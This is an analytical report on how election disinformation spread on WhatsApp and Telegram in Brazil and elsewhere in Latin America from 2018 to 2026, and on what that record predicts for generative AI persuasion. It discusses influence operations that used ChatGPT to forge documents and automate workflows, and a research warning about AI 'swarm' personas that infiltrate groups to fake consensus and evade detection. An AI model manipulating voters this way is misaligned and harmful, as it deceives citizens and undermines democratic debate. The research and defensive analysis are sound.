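# What Latin American election disinformation on messaging apps predicts about generative AI persuasion

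## Messaging apps in Latin American elections

Messaging apps carry a large share of political talk in Latin America, and false content sent through them has been a recurring worry at election time since 2018. The two most important apps are WhatsApp, which almost everyone with a phone uses, and Telegram, which has fewer users but much larger groups. People use both to write to relatives, colleagues and shops, so rumours about candidates appear alongside everyday messages. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, while "misinformation" refers to such content when nobody knows the intent. Most of the careful research comes from Brazil, and its findings may not hold in Mexico or Peru.

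Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, became a visible part of these elections around 2023. Its political effects are hard to study directly because the technology changes between one election and the next. The record of messaging apps helps because it covers several elections in which false content was already plentiful, cheap to produce and shared through private chats, which is close to the situation many people fear AI will create.

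### How the two apps work

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, encrypts private chats end to end, so only the people in a conversation, and not the company running the app, can read it. In *Eleições 2026*, a guide that Brazil's electoral courts host online, WhatsApp says that the encryption also covers groups and communities (bundles of related groups) and that users cannot turn it off.

WhatsApp still knows a good deal about accounts. It has each user's phone number, runs software that looks for accounts behaving abnormally, and keeps for six months the internet addresses from which Brazilian accounts connect. A court can order WhatsApp to hand over those addresses and then ask the internet provider which subscriber used them. WhatsApp cannot hand over the text of messages because it does not have it. The main exception is a chat that a user reports, since reporting sends the latest messages to WhatsApp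 for review. The company therefore acts mostly by banning accounts and hardly at all against particular messages.

Telegram encrypts ordinary chats only between the phone and its own servers, and it holds the keys. It offers end-to-end encryption only in optional "secret chats" between two people, never in groups. Telegram could therefore read what circulates in its groups, and how much it intervenes depends on company policy, whereas WhatsApp faces a technical barrier.

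The apps also differ in how large their groups can be. A WhatsApp group can hold 1,024 people, up from 256 in 2018. Telegram groups can hold 200,000, according to the Mozilla Foundation, whose case study of Brazil's 2022 election describes both apps as a mixture of private conversation and broadcasting. Both apps now offer channels, which are one-way feeds from an owner to any number of followers and are not end-to-end encrypted. Some groups are public, meaning that anyone with an invitation link can join, and people post those links on social media and websites. Researchers can join these groups too, so they know much more about public groups than about family chats.

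Messaging apps such as WhatsApp put the newest message at the top instead of sorting private messages by predicted interest. A message spreads only when a person or account passes it on. On Facebook or TikTok, by contrast, software chooses what each user sees and can show a post from an unknown account to millions of people in a day. To reach a large audience on a messaging app, a sender needs phone numbers, control of groups, or people willing to forward the message. WhatsApp also limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once.

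Recipients of a message on a messaging app usually see no count of likes and no replies from strangers, as the Mozilla Foundation points out. This is truer of private chats and WhatsApp groups than of Telegram channels, where each post shows how many people have viewed it. The recipient of a private message does see who sent it. Deutsche Welle's *Por que Whatsapp virou arma poderosa na campanha eleitoral* (2026) attributes WhatsApp's political force to this, because a message from an acquaintance carries more weight than official advertising. That is a journalist's explanation, not a measurement. If it is right, much of a message's persuasive power comes from the recipient's relationship with the sender rather than from the content, and an outsider would need someone the recipient knows to pass the message on.

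### Why so much politics passes through them

Price explains much of WhatsApp's early success. Text messages cost money when the app arrived, and WhatsApp messages cost almost nothing. Mobile operators then began to sell "zero-rated" plans, which do not count WhatsApp or Facebook use against the customer's data allowance. Operators in Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Colombia have sold such plans.

Zero-rating also affects what people can check. Someone who has used up their data can still receive a picture with a false caption, but cannot open the newspaper article that would correct it. The Mozilla Foundation cites a 2022 national household survey in which 92 million Brazilians, 62% of the country's internet users, went online only by phone. In that survey, 51% of all respondents said they verified information they found online, compared with 37% of phone-only users. This shows that the people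 most dependent on messaging apps are the least likely to look elsewhere. It does not show that the phone or the data plan causes the lack of checking, because the answers are self-reported and phone-only users are poorer on average.

In a 2023 Reuters Institute survey, 42% of Brazilians said they shared news through social media or messaging apps. Because the figure covers both, it is an upper bound for sharing on WhatsApp and Telegram. WhatsApp is also the standard messaging app in Mexico, Argentina and Colombia, but the Brazilian percentages are not a reliable guide to those countries, because news habits and competition from television, Facebook and TikTok differ.

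### The elections since 2018

The elections that come up most often in this field are these:

- Mexico, July 2018: Andrés Manuel López Obrador won the presidency with about 53% of the vote.
- Brazil, October 2018: Jair Bolsonaro beat Fernando Haddad in a runoff, amid press reports that businesses had paid for mass messaging (one message to very many people, through software or hired accounts) against Haddad's party.
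- Colombia, June 2022: Gustavo Petro beat Rodolfo Hernández in a runoff.
- Brazil, October 2022: Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat Bolsonaro by less than two percentage points, and in January 2023 Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the seats of government in Brasília.
- Argentina, November 2023: Javier Milei beat Sergio Massa in a runoff, after a campaign in which both camps circulated AI-made images.
- Mexico, June 2024: Claudia Sheinbaum won the presidency with about 60% of the vote.
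- Brazil, October 2024: voters chose mayors and councillors, in the first elections under the country's rules on AI in campaigns.
- Argentina, October 2025: Milei's party won the midterm elections to Congress.
- Chile, December 2025: José Antonio Kast beat Jeannette Jara in a presidential runoff.
- Peru, April 2026: more than thirty candidates stood in the first round of the presidential election.
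- Colombia, May 2026: the first round of the contest to succeed Petro took place.
- Brazil, October 2026: Lula won re-election in a runoff against Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and the former president's son.

Brazil's 2026 presidential election is the most recent large test. Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.79% of the valid votes to Flávio Bolsonaro's 48.21%, according to the official tally in Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). The margin of 4,430,191 votes was wider than in 2014 or 2022, according to Estadão Conteúdo's *Diferença de Lula para Flávio foi de 4.430.191 votos* (2026). Bolsonaro had led the first round three weeks earlier, by roughly 47% to 45%.

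Bolsonaro refused to concede that night and called for the election to be annulled. He objected to an order that Supreme Court justice Cristiano Zanin had issued three minutes before the polls were due to close, keeping them open for two more hours. Bolsonaro called the move unprecedented, but AsiaOne's *Bolsonaro calls for Brazil election results to be 'annulled' after loss* (2026) reported that both campaigns had asked for it, Lula's because of trouble with buses in São Paulo and Salvador, and Bolsonaro's because of heavy rain in the south.

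The call for annulment lasted a day. Grandi (2026), in *Flávio pedirá cassação da chapa de Lula e evita falar em anulação*, reports that even allies disliked the refusal to concede. Bolsonaro then said in a statement that the election was over and announced a plan to sue for the removal of Lula and the vice-president, Geraldo Alckmin, for abuse of economic power. Specialists quoted in BBC's *Flávio muda a rota e agora fala em cassar a chapa Lula-Alckmin* (2026) thought the case for annulment had become too weak to pursue. In early November a suit by another party, Novo, against the winning ticket was before the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs Brazil's elections, writes the campaign rules and judges breaches of them. Experts told Prazeres (2026), in *O que diz a ação no TSE que pede cassação da chapa*, that the suit was unlikely to remove Lula and Alckmin from office.

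The campaign included AI-made content from both political camps. *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* (Capoccia, 2026) lists deepfakes of journalists, which showed them saying or doing things they had not, and AI avatars posing as analysts. The challenge to the result, however, rested on a real court order extending voting hours. Capoccia notes that several lawyers thought the order had no legal basis and that the electoral prosecutors had opposed longer hours. The story was misleading because it left out that Bolsonaro's side had also asked for the extension. It also had a ready audience, since Jair Bolsonaro had warned of losing to fraud as early as September 2018, without concrete evidence then or later, according to the Mozilla Foundation. One episode cannot show that AI content was unimportant in 2026, but it does show that a fraud claim without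 fabricated content at its centre can reach the whole country and the president of the United States, who called the election rigged.

### Reasoning from the older case to the newer one

In this report, generative AI persuasion means using generative AI to change people's political beliefs or actions. It takes two forms. In the first, someone uses AI to make a single item, such as a fake recording, a cartoon or a paragraph of text, and sends it to many people. In the second, which researchers call conversational persuasion, an AI system talks with one person and adapts its arguments to that person's replies.

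The first form fits the messaging-app record closely. An AI-made video still has to be sent from a phone number to a group. Its viewers are the same voters, with the same party loyalties and data plans, and the courts and fact-checkers responding to it also dealt with earlier disinformation. AI does change the cost of making content, how real it looks or sounds, and whether it can reply to people. The older record is a poor guide where the outcome depended on any of these, and a good guide otherwise.

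How much AI increases the amount of false content that reaches people depends on what limited senders before, which researchers can learn from the older cases. Consider a hypothetical group that spends a fifth of its budget on making false content and the rest on phone numbers, accounts and staff to deliver it. If AI makes production free, the group can deliver 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much for the same money. If production had taken four fifths of the budget, it could deliver five times as much. This calculation assumes that AI doesn't change the cost of delivery. Software agents that open and run accounts by themselves would lower that cost too, making the gain larger.

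Detectability is the chance that someone outside the chat finds an item and recognises it for what it is. Encryption makes items equally hard to find whether a person or a machine made them, so the experience of 2018 and 2022 should apply almost unchanged to finding AI content. Greater realism makes such content harder to recognise. Researchers have also relied heavily on looking for identical texts that many accounts post at nearly the same moment, and AI would weaken this method because it can reword a message for each recipient.

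The third quantity is effect, the change in what voters believe or do. It depends on how many people see the content, how many of those pay attention, and how much it influences each of them. A flood of new items may raise the first number and do little for the other two, particularly if the extra messages go to people who already agree with them. The older studies can put rough limits on all three for one-way content, but they are much less useful for conversation, because no campaign before generative AI could hold a long, tailored exchange with millions of voters at once. Evidence on conversation has to come from chatbot experiments, whose subjects have typically agreed to take part, unlike a voter on WhatsApp. WhatsApp also does not allow candidates or campaigns to use its business platform, the official route for automated messaging, so a campaign chatbot there would have to break the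 rules or run on ordinary accounts and risk a ban.

The parts that "stay the same" have also changed somewhat. Since 2018, WhatsApp has quadrupled its group size, added channels and tightened forwarding. The TSE has written rules for AI, and voters have had eight years to grow warier of messages in family chats. A simple comparison of 2018 with 2026 would attribute to AI some changes that had other causes. The elections from 2024 onwards are still the best available check on the predictions, provided that anyone using them considers what else had changed by then.

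## Organised mass messaging and what AI changes for the sender

To reach a million strangers through private chats, a sender needs money, a list of phone numbers, accounts to write from, and something to send. Recipients then have to open the message, and the operation works far better if they, or volunteers who already run political groups, pass it on. A shortage of any of these limits the whole operation. Newspaper investigations, disclosures from WhatsApp and a three-year court case make Brazil's 2018 presidential election the best-documented example.

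### The 2018 scandal in Brazil

On 18 October 2018, ten days before the runoff between Bolsonaro and Haddad, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported that companies were buying packages of mass messages against Haddad's Workers' Party (PT) and preparing a big operation for the following week. The contracts were worth up to R$12 million each and covered hundreds of millions of messages, according to a summary on the Brazilian news site Congresso em Foco. Folha named the retail chain Havan as a buyer, but Havan's owner, an open supporter of Bolsonaro, denied it. If the story was right, the purchases were illegal, because Brazilian law forbids companies to donate to campaigns and the spending was undeclared. The same day, Haddad accused Bolsonaro of allowing friendly businessmen to pay secretly for slander, Fox News (2018) reported.

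A second Folha story, on 2 December, alleged that the accounts that sent the messages involved fraud with taxpayer numbers. The PT's coalition filed a lawsuit based on the story, claiming that someone had obtained the data of 10,000 people born between 1932 and 1953 and used it to register SIM cards for WhatsApp accounts. The *WhatsApp Spam Report* (2019), by the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, notes that the origin of the databases of recipients' phone numbers was obscure and that Brazil prohibits the sale of such databases.

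In 2019 WhatsApp acknowledged that companies had sent bulk messages during the campaign, in breach of its terms. The details are in the lead judge's opinion in the TSE's *Ação de Investigação Judicial Eleitoral 0601968-80.2018.6.00.0000* (2021), which dealt with that lawsuit and another about Folha's first story. WhatsApp told the court that four firms (Yacows, SMSMarket, Quick Mobile and Croc Services) had openly advertised services that broke its rules. It banned an account connected with Yacows on 11 October 2018. On 25 October it banned two more accounts, which phone operators had traced to SMSMarket, after its software detected behaviour typical of automated sending. The runoff was three days later, and messages those accounts had already sent stayed on people's phones.

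An advertisement that WhatsApp quoted in its legal notice to a business linked to Yacows gives a rough idea of capacity. The business offered three shifts of work a day and between 40,000 and 75,000 messages daily. At the higher rate, it could have sent 750,000 messages in the ten days between Folha's story and the runoff. Sending 100 million in that time would have taken more than 130 such operations. The business also advertised "millions" of messages, and forwarding would have added to any total, so the volumes Folha reported were possible, but nobody has documented them.

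The paid firms were also only part of the operation. The opinion quotes the legal scholar Francisco Brito Cruz, who described Bolsonaro's WhatsApp campaign as combining long-standing activists and professional services, with administrators of different groups seeking each other out to coordinate. Tércio Arnaud Tomaz's career shows how a supporter could become part of the operation. In 2015, before he had met Bolsonaro, he started a Facebook page supporting him that gained about 100,000 followers a month. An aide to one of Bolsonaro's sons then got in touch, and after the election Tomaz had a job in the presidency. An audience like that takes years to build, far longer than it takes a campaign to hire a bulk sender.

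### What the electoral court decided

The TSE unanimously dismissed both suits on 28 October 2021, Congresso em Foco reported. But the lead judge, Luis Felipe Salomão, found it proven that an organised network of supporters and people close to Bolsonaro had used mass messaging to benefit him and his running mate, Hamilton Mourão. A majority of the court agreed with Salomão on these facts, according to the newspaper O Popular.

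The evidence that firms sent messages in bulk during the campaign is strong, since WhatsApp detected it on its own service. There is weaker evidence about whom the firms were working for, because the bans do not show who the clients were or what the messages said. Salomão drew the connection from the testimony of two members of Congress who had sided with Bolsonaro in 2018, from police reports, and from research by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Much of this material concerns Facebook and Instagram. One of the witnesses, Joice Hasselmann, testified that bots that sent messages cost about R$15,000 to R$20,000 and often ran through providers abroad.

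Salomão found that the evidence could not establish what the messages said, how voters responded, how many messages were sent, how far the candidates took part, or whether companies had paid. He saw signs that Bolsonaro had known of the sending but did not think they were enough on their own to prove the case. The messages' content and reach could not be recovered, because WhatsApp had never held the texts and its six-month limit on keeping user records had passed by the time it answered the court in November 2019. Company payments, though, would have left traces in bank accounts, and the PT's coalition asked for the bank records of people and firms under investigation. Salomão declined, reasoning that these records would not reveal the content or reach of the messages and so would not change the outcome. Folha's central claim, that businesses paid, therefore remains neither proved nor refuted.

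Congresso em Foco also reported that the judges had seen no evidence of harm to the election result. But under Brazilian law, as Salomão's opinion explains, the test for abuse is how grave the circumstances were, not whether it could have changed the result. He thought nobody could judge that gravity without knowing the content of the messages and how many people received them. For future elections, the court ruled that mass messaging with disinformation about the election can amount to abuse of economic power or misuse of the media, according to the TSE's digest of its rulings. Justice Alexandre de Moraes warned that next time those responsible would lose their mandates and go to jail. In December the court wrote the principle into its rules for 2022, O Popular reported.

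### Measures aimed at senders

In October 2018 Daniels, a WhatsApp vice-president, wrote in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that the company was removing hundreds of thousands of accounts for spam and blocking thousands a day as they were created. Those figures cover all spam, so they do not measure political messaging. Daniels also pointed to the small size of groups as a protection, since a sender would need more than 4,000 of them to reach a million people. That protection has weakened because WhatsApp groups can now be four times as large. A sender could reach a million people through fewer than 1,000 full WhatsApp groups, or through five full groups on Telegram.

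Other measures help users turn away strangers. When someone outside a user's contacts first writes to them, WhatsApp lets the user block or report the sender, and users can decide who may add them to groups. WhatsApp also bars campaigns from its Business Platform, so honest campaigns have to use ordinary accounts and volunteers. Even then, a candidate or party that messages people without their consent risks a ban, whether or not the messages are automated. It is hard to say how much these rules hinder dishonest campaigns, because the firms of 2018 were already breaking WhatsApp's terms.

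The public in Brazil can also report suspected mass messaging to the TSE, which passes the accounts on to WhatsApp for investigation. A tally published by the TSE covers 27 September to 26 October. It gives no year but is almost certainly from 2020, when the pandemic delayed the municipal elections and official campaigning began on 27 September. Campaigns in other recent elections began in August. The court received 1,037 complaints, discarded 17 that were unrelated to the election and sent on the other 1,020. These yielded 720 valid accounts, of which WhatsApp banned 256, or just over 35%.

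According to the tally, WhatsApp's automatic system had already caught "more than 80%". This must mean 80% of the 256 banned accounts, because 80% of the 720 would be 576, more than twice the number of bans. On that reading, at least 205 accounts had been banned before WhatsApp reviewed the complaints, and a month of public reporting led to at most 51 bans. The other 464 accounts stayed open. Some of their owners may have done nothing wrong, and others may have sent in bulk without leaving enough evidence. The complaints gave the TSE some view of what voters were receiving, but software that monitors how accounts behave caught most of the accounts that were banned.

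### What AI makes cheaper

Most of the cost of bulk messaging comes from delivery. Writing a text costs the same whether a thousand people receive it or ten million, but each delivery needs a recipient's number and a sending account that still works. To use Folha's unproved figures as an example, if R$12 million bought 100 million messages, each delivery cost 12 centavos. Paying a writer and a designer R$60,000 together would have added 0.5% to the bill. A campaign that replaced both with AI could have used the savings to send 0.5% more messages.

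The saving is much larger if the sender wants a different text for every recipient. If a person needs one minute to adapt a message, adapting 100 million would take more than 800 years of full-time work, so no campaign in 2018 could have attempted it. A language model can do it very cheaply. Imitating a politician's voice has also become cheaper, since it once took a mimic or a sound editor and now takes software and a recording. AI therefore changes what a bulk sender can put in its messages much more than how many it can send.

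AI translation matters mainly to foreign senders. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to produce long Spanish articles, which Latin American news sites then published. Before AI, an operator who didn't write Spanish well would have had to hire someone who did.

AI saves the most labour in answering replies. If a sender messages 75,000 people in a day and 2% of them reply, it has 1,500 conversations to keep up. At ten minutes each, they would take about 31 people a full working day. The operations of 2018 presumably ignored most replies for this reason. An AI system could answer all of them, though its answers might not persuade anyone.

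AI doesn't supply the phone number that every WhatsApp account needs. In Brazil a number must have a registered owner, which is why the second Folha story was about stolen identities. AI can help sort a list of voters' numbers, but someone still has to leak or sell the list. Better writing also doesn't make an account behave less like a bulk sender. AI can, however, do some of the work of running accounts. Operators of a covert campaign that OpenAI exposed in 2026 used ChatGPT to help automate and scale their workflow as well as to write posts, and as software agents improve, one person should be able to manage more accounts. The accounts still cost money, and WhatsApp can still ban them.

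Trust is harder to price. Members of a family group know each other, so someone they don't know is still a stranger even if he writes perfect Portuguese. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told LAist in 2024 that AI helps covert operators with volume and translation but not with their main difficulty, which is distribution. He was describing operations that used that year's models and that OpenAI had caught, so newer cases are a better test.

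### Two Russian operations in Latin America

A Russian campaign in Argentina paid for distribution, using newspapers rather than phones. According to the Odessa Journal, which is Ukrainian and so not neutral, intermediaries presenting themselves as "business groups" brought articles to editors, who admitted publishing them without properly checking who had written them. One article falsely claimed that Chile had arrested saboteurs sent by President Milei to attack a gas pipeline. The campaign also commissioned graffiti and hung banners at football matches. The journal suspects that much of the money meant for journalists never reached them. Middlemen are expensive in this way, and a language model does not replace them, because they are paid for the trust editors place in them.

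The second operation did use AI. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned the accounts of a Russian group active across Latin America. The group had set up a Social Research Center, supposedly devoted to relations between India and Latin America, and ran it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the group hired local researchers on salaries and never told them who employed them. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of this material appeared to be the employees' own work and not AI output.

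The group's most elaborate hoax took place in Peru. The operators posed as education officials in Lima and wrote to schools, instructing them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators reported that some schools complied and sent photographs. OpenAI confirmed that stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them. The evidence for what the schools did is weaker, because OpenAI also found that the operators exaggerated their successes in reports to their superiors.

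ChatGPT played a modest part in the operation. The operators used it mainly to write those internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to translate and edit, to forge supposedly leaked documents and to write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of a six-point scale of how far a campaign reaches into public debate, the highest rating it had given to any operation it disrupted. It also said that the Russian operation and an Iranian one it exposed the same day "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

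As the cost argument predicts, AI saved the operators time on desk work, but they still paid for staff and a respectable front, borrowed the authority of a government office, and relied on real editors to reach readers. The Iranian operation is a useful comparison because the same people tried both methods. Antoniuk reports that they generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies, and also placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One of those outlets had almost two million Facebook followers.

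Campaigns that used AI text but had little real standing did worse. A Russian front that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, the International Burke Institute, listed experts from the Council on Foreign Relations who had never heard of it. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 34 of 36 of the institute's articles were copies, and that the campaign's reach was limited, although some of its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI put another AI-assisted campaign, about technology and tariffs, in its lowest category after finding that most of the posts drew little or no response.

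OpenAI chose these few cases. It sees only what people do in ChatGPT, so the Russian group may have made its campaign material with other tools. Lautman cites an investigation that found invoices for both ChatGPT and Claude, a rival model, at Politology, a Russian influence network possibly linked to the group. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, had already warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into an earlier OpenAI report. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT, so it has some interest in describing the tool's misuse as a matter of convenience.

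WhatsApp's encryption does not hide what a sender types into a commercial chatbot, so using one created a record that investigators of the 2018 case never had. The TSE could not learn what the bulk senders had written or for whom. In 2026 OpenAI could read the operators' reports to their superiors, which revealed more about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

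### Swarms of AI-run accounts

In the cases so far, people have used AI as an office tool. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) warns of a more ambitious use. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas, which could study a community, join it, try out many versions of an argument and stay for months. The paper identifies false consensus as the main danger. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to have reached it independently, and a swarm can make one operator's message look like the independent opinion of many people.

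If this works, it undermines the claim that AI doesn't change distribution. The personas would build their own audience by behaving like members of the group, as volunteers did in 2018. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge some of the evidence against this. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its Twitter operation in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of an operation that people had to run by hand. But if the posts failed because they kept reaching the same few users, more and better posts would not have helped. A swarm would have to reach new people, and the article argues that it could but gives no example of one that has.

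The authors also say their predictions are conditional and apply above all where recommendation software and advertising reward coordinated activity. Private chats on WhatsApp have neither. A swarm there cannot push a message into strangers' feeds by liking it, and a thousand personas need a thousand phone numbers. Political discussion in public groups is more exposed. If 50 members of a group do most of the talking, ten AI personas joining in would be a sixth of the active voices, a far larger share than thousands of accounts could have on a big social network.

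None of the 2026 operations described above fits the definition of a swarm. This is some evidence that swarms are not about to become widespread, although an effective swarm would be hard to recognise and the software is improving quickly. It is still unclear whether AI personas can win the trust of messaging-app groups whose members have never met them. Bolsonaro's campaign had people who could do this in 2018, but it could not recruit thousands of them on demand.

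## How messages spread through groups and channels

On WhatsApp, a message reaches new people only when someone posts it in another chat, so it spreads between groups through people who belong to more than one. A man who is in a group for a candidate's supporters, a group of old classmates and a family group can pass a video from the first to the other two in seconds. His cousin can then forward it from the family group to her church group. The video's route depends on which groups have members in common and what those members think is worth passing on, rather than on ranking software.

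Each time a message is forwarded, the recipient also sees a new sender. The cousin got the video from a relative, and the people at her church get it from her. WhatsApp labels forwarded messages to warn that the sender may not be the author, but the label doesn't name the author. The bulk senders of 2018 wrote to strangers, but anyone who received one of their messages two or three forwards later probably got it from someone they knew. AI-made content can spread in the same way. Once the first few listeners have forwarded a fake recording, people pass it on to others they know without being paid.

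### Political groups in Brazil in 2018

Resende, Melo and colleagues (2019) carried out one of the first large studies of this kind of spread, *(Mis)Information Dissemination in WhatsApp*. They searched Google, Twitter and Facebook for invitation links to Brazilian political groups and joined as many as their phones could handle. During the first-round campaign of 2018 they followed 364 groups, with 18,725 users and 789,914 messages. They focused on the 110,954 images, because software can recognise copies of the same picture in different groups.

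Most images barely spread. The average image appeared once, and the most popular one appeared 125 times. Activity was also uneven among users. Those who posted images posted 10 each on average, but one posted 1,612.

Fact-checkers had found misinformation in 85 of the images. These images accounted for fewer than 1,200 posts, about 1% of all image posts, but at least one of them appeared in 44% of the groups. A small number of posts can therefore carry misinformation into many groups. Fact-checkers tend to pick items that are already popular, so the 85 were bound to have spread further than most, and their reach does not show that falsehood itself helps an image spread.

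Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) mapped how such groups connect in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They followed 414 Brazilian groups with 17,465 users from mid-August to 1 November 2018, and linked two groups if they shared a member. The map had 1,400 links, so the average group was linked to almost seven others. About 65% of the groups formed a single cluster, and the average distance between groups was just over three links. A message posted anywhere in the cluster therefore had to be forwarded about three times to reach most of the rest. Some of the groups outside the cluster may have been connected through groups that the researchers had not joined.

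Busy groups also tended to share members with other busy groups. A campaign therefore gains more from getting a message into one well-connected group than into several isolated ones, so it is worth some effort to find a well-connected group.

Among images that appeared in at least two groups, 80% were last seen within two days of their first appearance. The few that lasted longer accounted for much of the sharing. In Brazil, about 40% of shares came more than a day after an image first appeared, and 20% came more than a week after. A correction that takes a day is therefore late for most images, but it could still come before many shares of the most persistent ones.

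All of this concerns public groups, whereas most conversations on WhatsApp are private. Melo and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 58% of Brazilian WhatsApp users said they were in groups with people they did not know, and any member of such a group could forward its messages to a private chat. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) describes a tool that lets volunteers donate data from their chats to researchers. Only around 1% of the content from donors in India and in Brazil was "frequently forwarded", WhatsApp's term for a message that has gone through at least five forwards in a row, and most of what the donors received was not forwarded at all. At that rate, someone who gets 200 messages a day would see about two frequently forwarded messages daily, which could still add up to several hundred over a year.

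Viral messages also reach private groups outside Brazil. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues collected hundreds of them, with participants' consent, from private groups in Colombia, India and Indonesia for *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*. It is uncertain whether political groups in Colombia and Mexico are as tightly linked as those in Brazil, because no map of them comparable to the Brazilian ones has become a standard reference.

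### Telegram's large groups and channels

Messages on Telegram depend less on long chains of forwarding to spread, because a single post can have a very large audience from the start. Bentes (2023), in *Comunicação política da extrema-direita nas eleições de 2022*, writes that the main move of Brazil's far right to Telegram came in January 2021, when Bolsonaro opened an official channel and urged supporters to follow him there. Larger platforms had begun to suspend politicians and their followers, most famously Donald Trump. Telegram moderated less and offered search and hashtags. Some of the roughly 230 political groups and channels in the monitoring system Bentes used had thousands or even millions of members.

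*Identification of Opinion Leaders in a Telegram Network of Forwarded Messages* (2023) traced the original sources of messages forwarded into 25 groups that supported Bolsonaro, then the incumbent, in August of the 2022 campaign. Of the roughly 240 sources that appeared at least 50 times, 142 were channels, 94 were individual users, and only three were other groups. The groups were thus places where people brought posts from channels to discuss and pass on.

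Those 25 groups produced about 195,000 messages that month, or roughly 250 per group per day. Few members can have read them all. If someone used AI to add 50 messages a day to such a group, those messages would mostly compete with ones that members were already skipping.

Regattieri and Salles (2024) compared WhatsApp and Telegram over a longer period in *Election Manipulation in Brazil's 2022 General Elections*, a Mozilla Foundation case study. From January 2021 to the runoff in October 2022, they collected 99,894 messages about electoral fraud from 390 WhatsApp groups and 167,315 from 864 Telegram groups and channels. Telegram volume jumped around political events, such as the Independence Day rallies of September 2021, while WhatsApp volume was steadier. The researchers suggest that people may have used WhatsApp more evenly, or that its anti-spam measures may have reduced the peaks.

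Researchers studying Telegram distinguished "influencers", the groups and channels that shared a message first, from "amplifiers", which repeated it. The amplifiers had more connections and so a greater reach. A new source of AI-made videos would not need a large following if established amplifiers repeated its videos. Without them, it would have to build an audience from nothing, as Bolsonaro's early supporters did.

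Individuals can also act as relays. *Unraveling User Coordination on Telegram* (Venâncio, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) analysed 620,000 messages from 256 groups around the two rounds of voting in 2022 and the riots of 8 January 2023. It identified key users who passed messages on to a wider audience and "may be orchestrating" the distribution. A central position in a network is weak evidence of orchestration, since an unpaid enthusiast who forwards political videos all day would occupy the same position as a paid operative. Bentes describes earlier research on such people, who look like ordinary members, though counting their posts shows that they post more than most and rarely go many days without posting. Software can easily imitate this habit. Choosing posts that a particular group will welcome takes more skill, but current language models can probably do that too.

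### Movement between apps and open platforms

Much of what people forward on messaging apps comes from outside the apps. Regattieri and Salles extracted 7,356 different links to 723 websites from the messages about fraud in their dataset. YouTube and partisan news sites were among the most shared, and some of the news sites ran their own Telegram channels. Regattieri and Salles describe this material as a reservoir that supporters could draw on whenever fraud came up.

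In *Brazilian Capitol attack*, Ozawa, Lukito and colleagues (2024) examined whether changes in message volume appeared first on Twitter or on WhatsApp. They counted daily messages containing "patriotas", the name Bolsonaro's supporters had adopted, in public WhatsApp groups between September 2022 and January 2023. The number of groups grew from 14,480 to 19,718 over the period. They compared the counts with 1.4 million tweets that used the word as a hashtag. Changes in volume on Twitter predicted changes on WhatsApp two to four days later, but changes on WhatsApp did not predict later changes on Twitter.

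The authors think that supporters first published propaganda openly on Twitter and that users then spread it on WhatsApp of their own accord. They used a Granger-causality test, which only measures whether past values of one series help to forecast another. The result would be the same if Twitter users simply reacted faster to the same news. The study also tracked a single keyword, which appeared in just 16,238 WhatsApp messages, or about one per group in five months. The result is reasonable evidence that open platforms led in this episode, but the study did not trace individual messages between the platforms.

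Some of the false images shared on WhatsApp in 2018 seem to have started there. Resende and colleagues searched for each image on the web and estimated when it had first appeared there. About a third of the images with misinformation appeared in the WhatsApp groups before they appeared on the web, compared with 3% of other images. The dates are rough because they depend on when Google indexed a page, and the sample of false images was small.

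This traffic matters for AI because open platforms can identify which AI-made content appeals to people before it reaches messaging apps. Someone can post 50 AI-made videos on TikTok, use its ranking algorithm to find the two that viewers enjoy, and rely on supporters to share those two in their chats. WhatsApp's lack of a ranking algorithm gives little protection against content that has already succeeded under one elsewhere.

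### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp once let users forward a message to as many as 256 chats at a time. On 19 July 2018, after rumours on the app had been linked to lynchings in India, it announced a test of lower limits in the blog post *More changes to forwarding*. The limit was five chats in India and 20 elsewhere, including Brazil during its 2018 election. It was five worldwide by May 2019, when Resende and colleagues published their study. In 2020 WhatsApp announced, in *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private*, that a message already forwarded many times could be forwarded to only one chat at a time. Haslam later reported a trial of a further restriction on any previously forwarded message, in *WhatsApp is limiting how people forward messages to each other*.

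WhatsApp's guide for Brazil's 2026 elections gives the current rules:

- A user can forward a message to at most five chats at a time.
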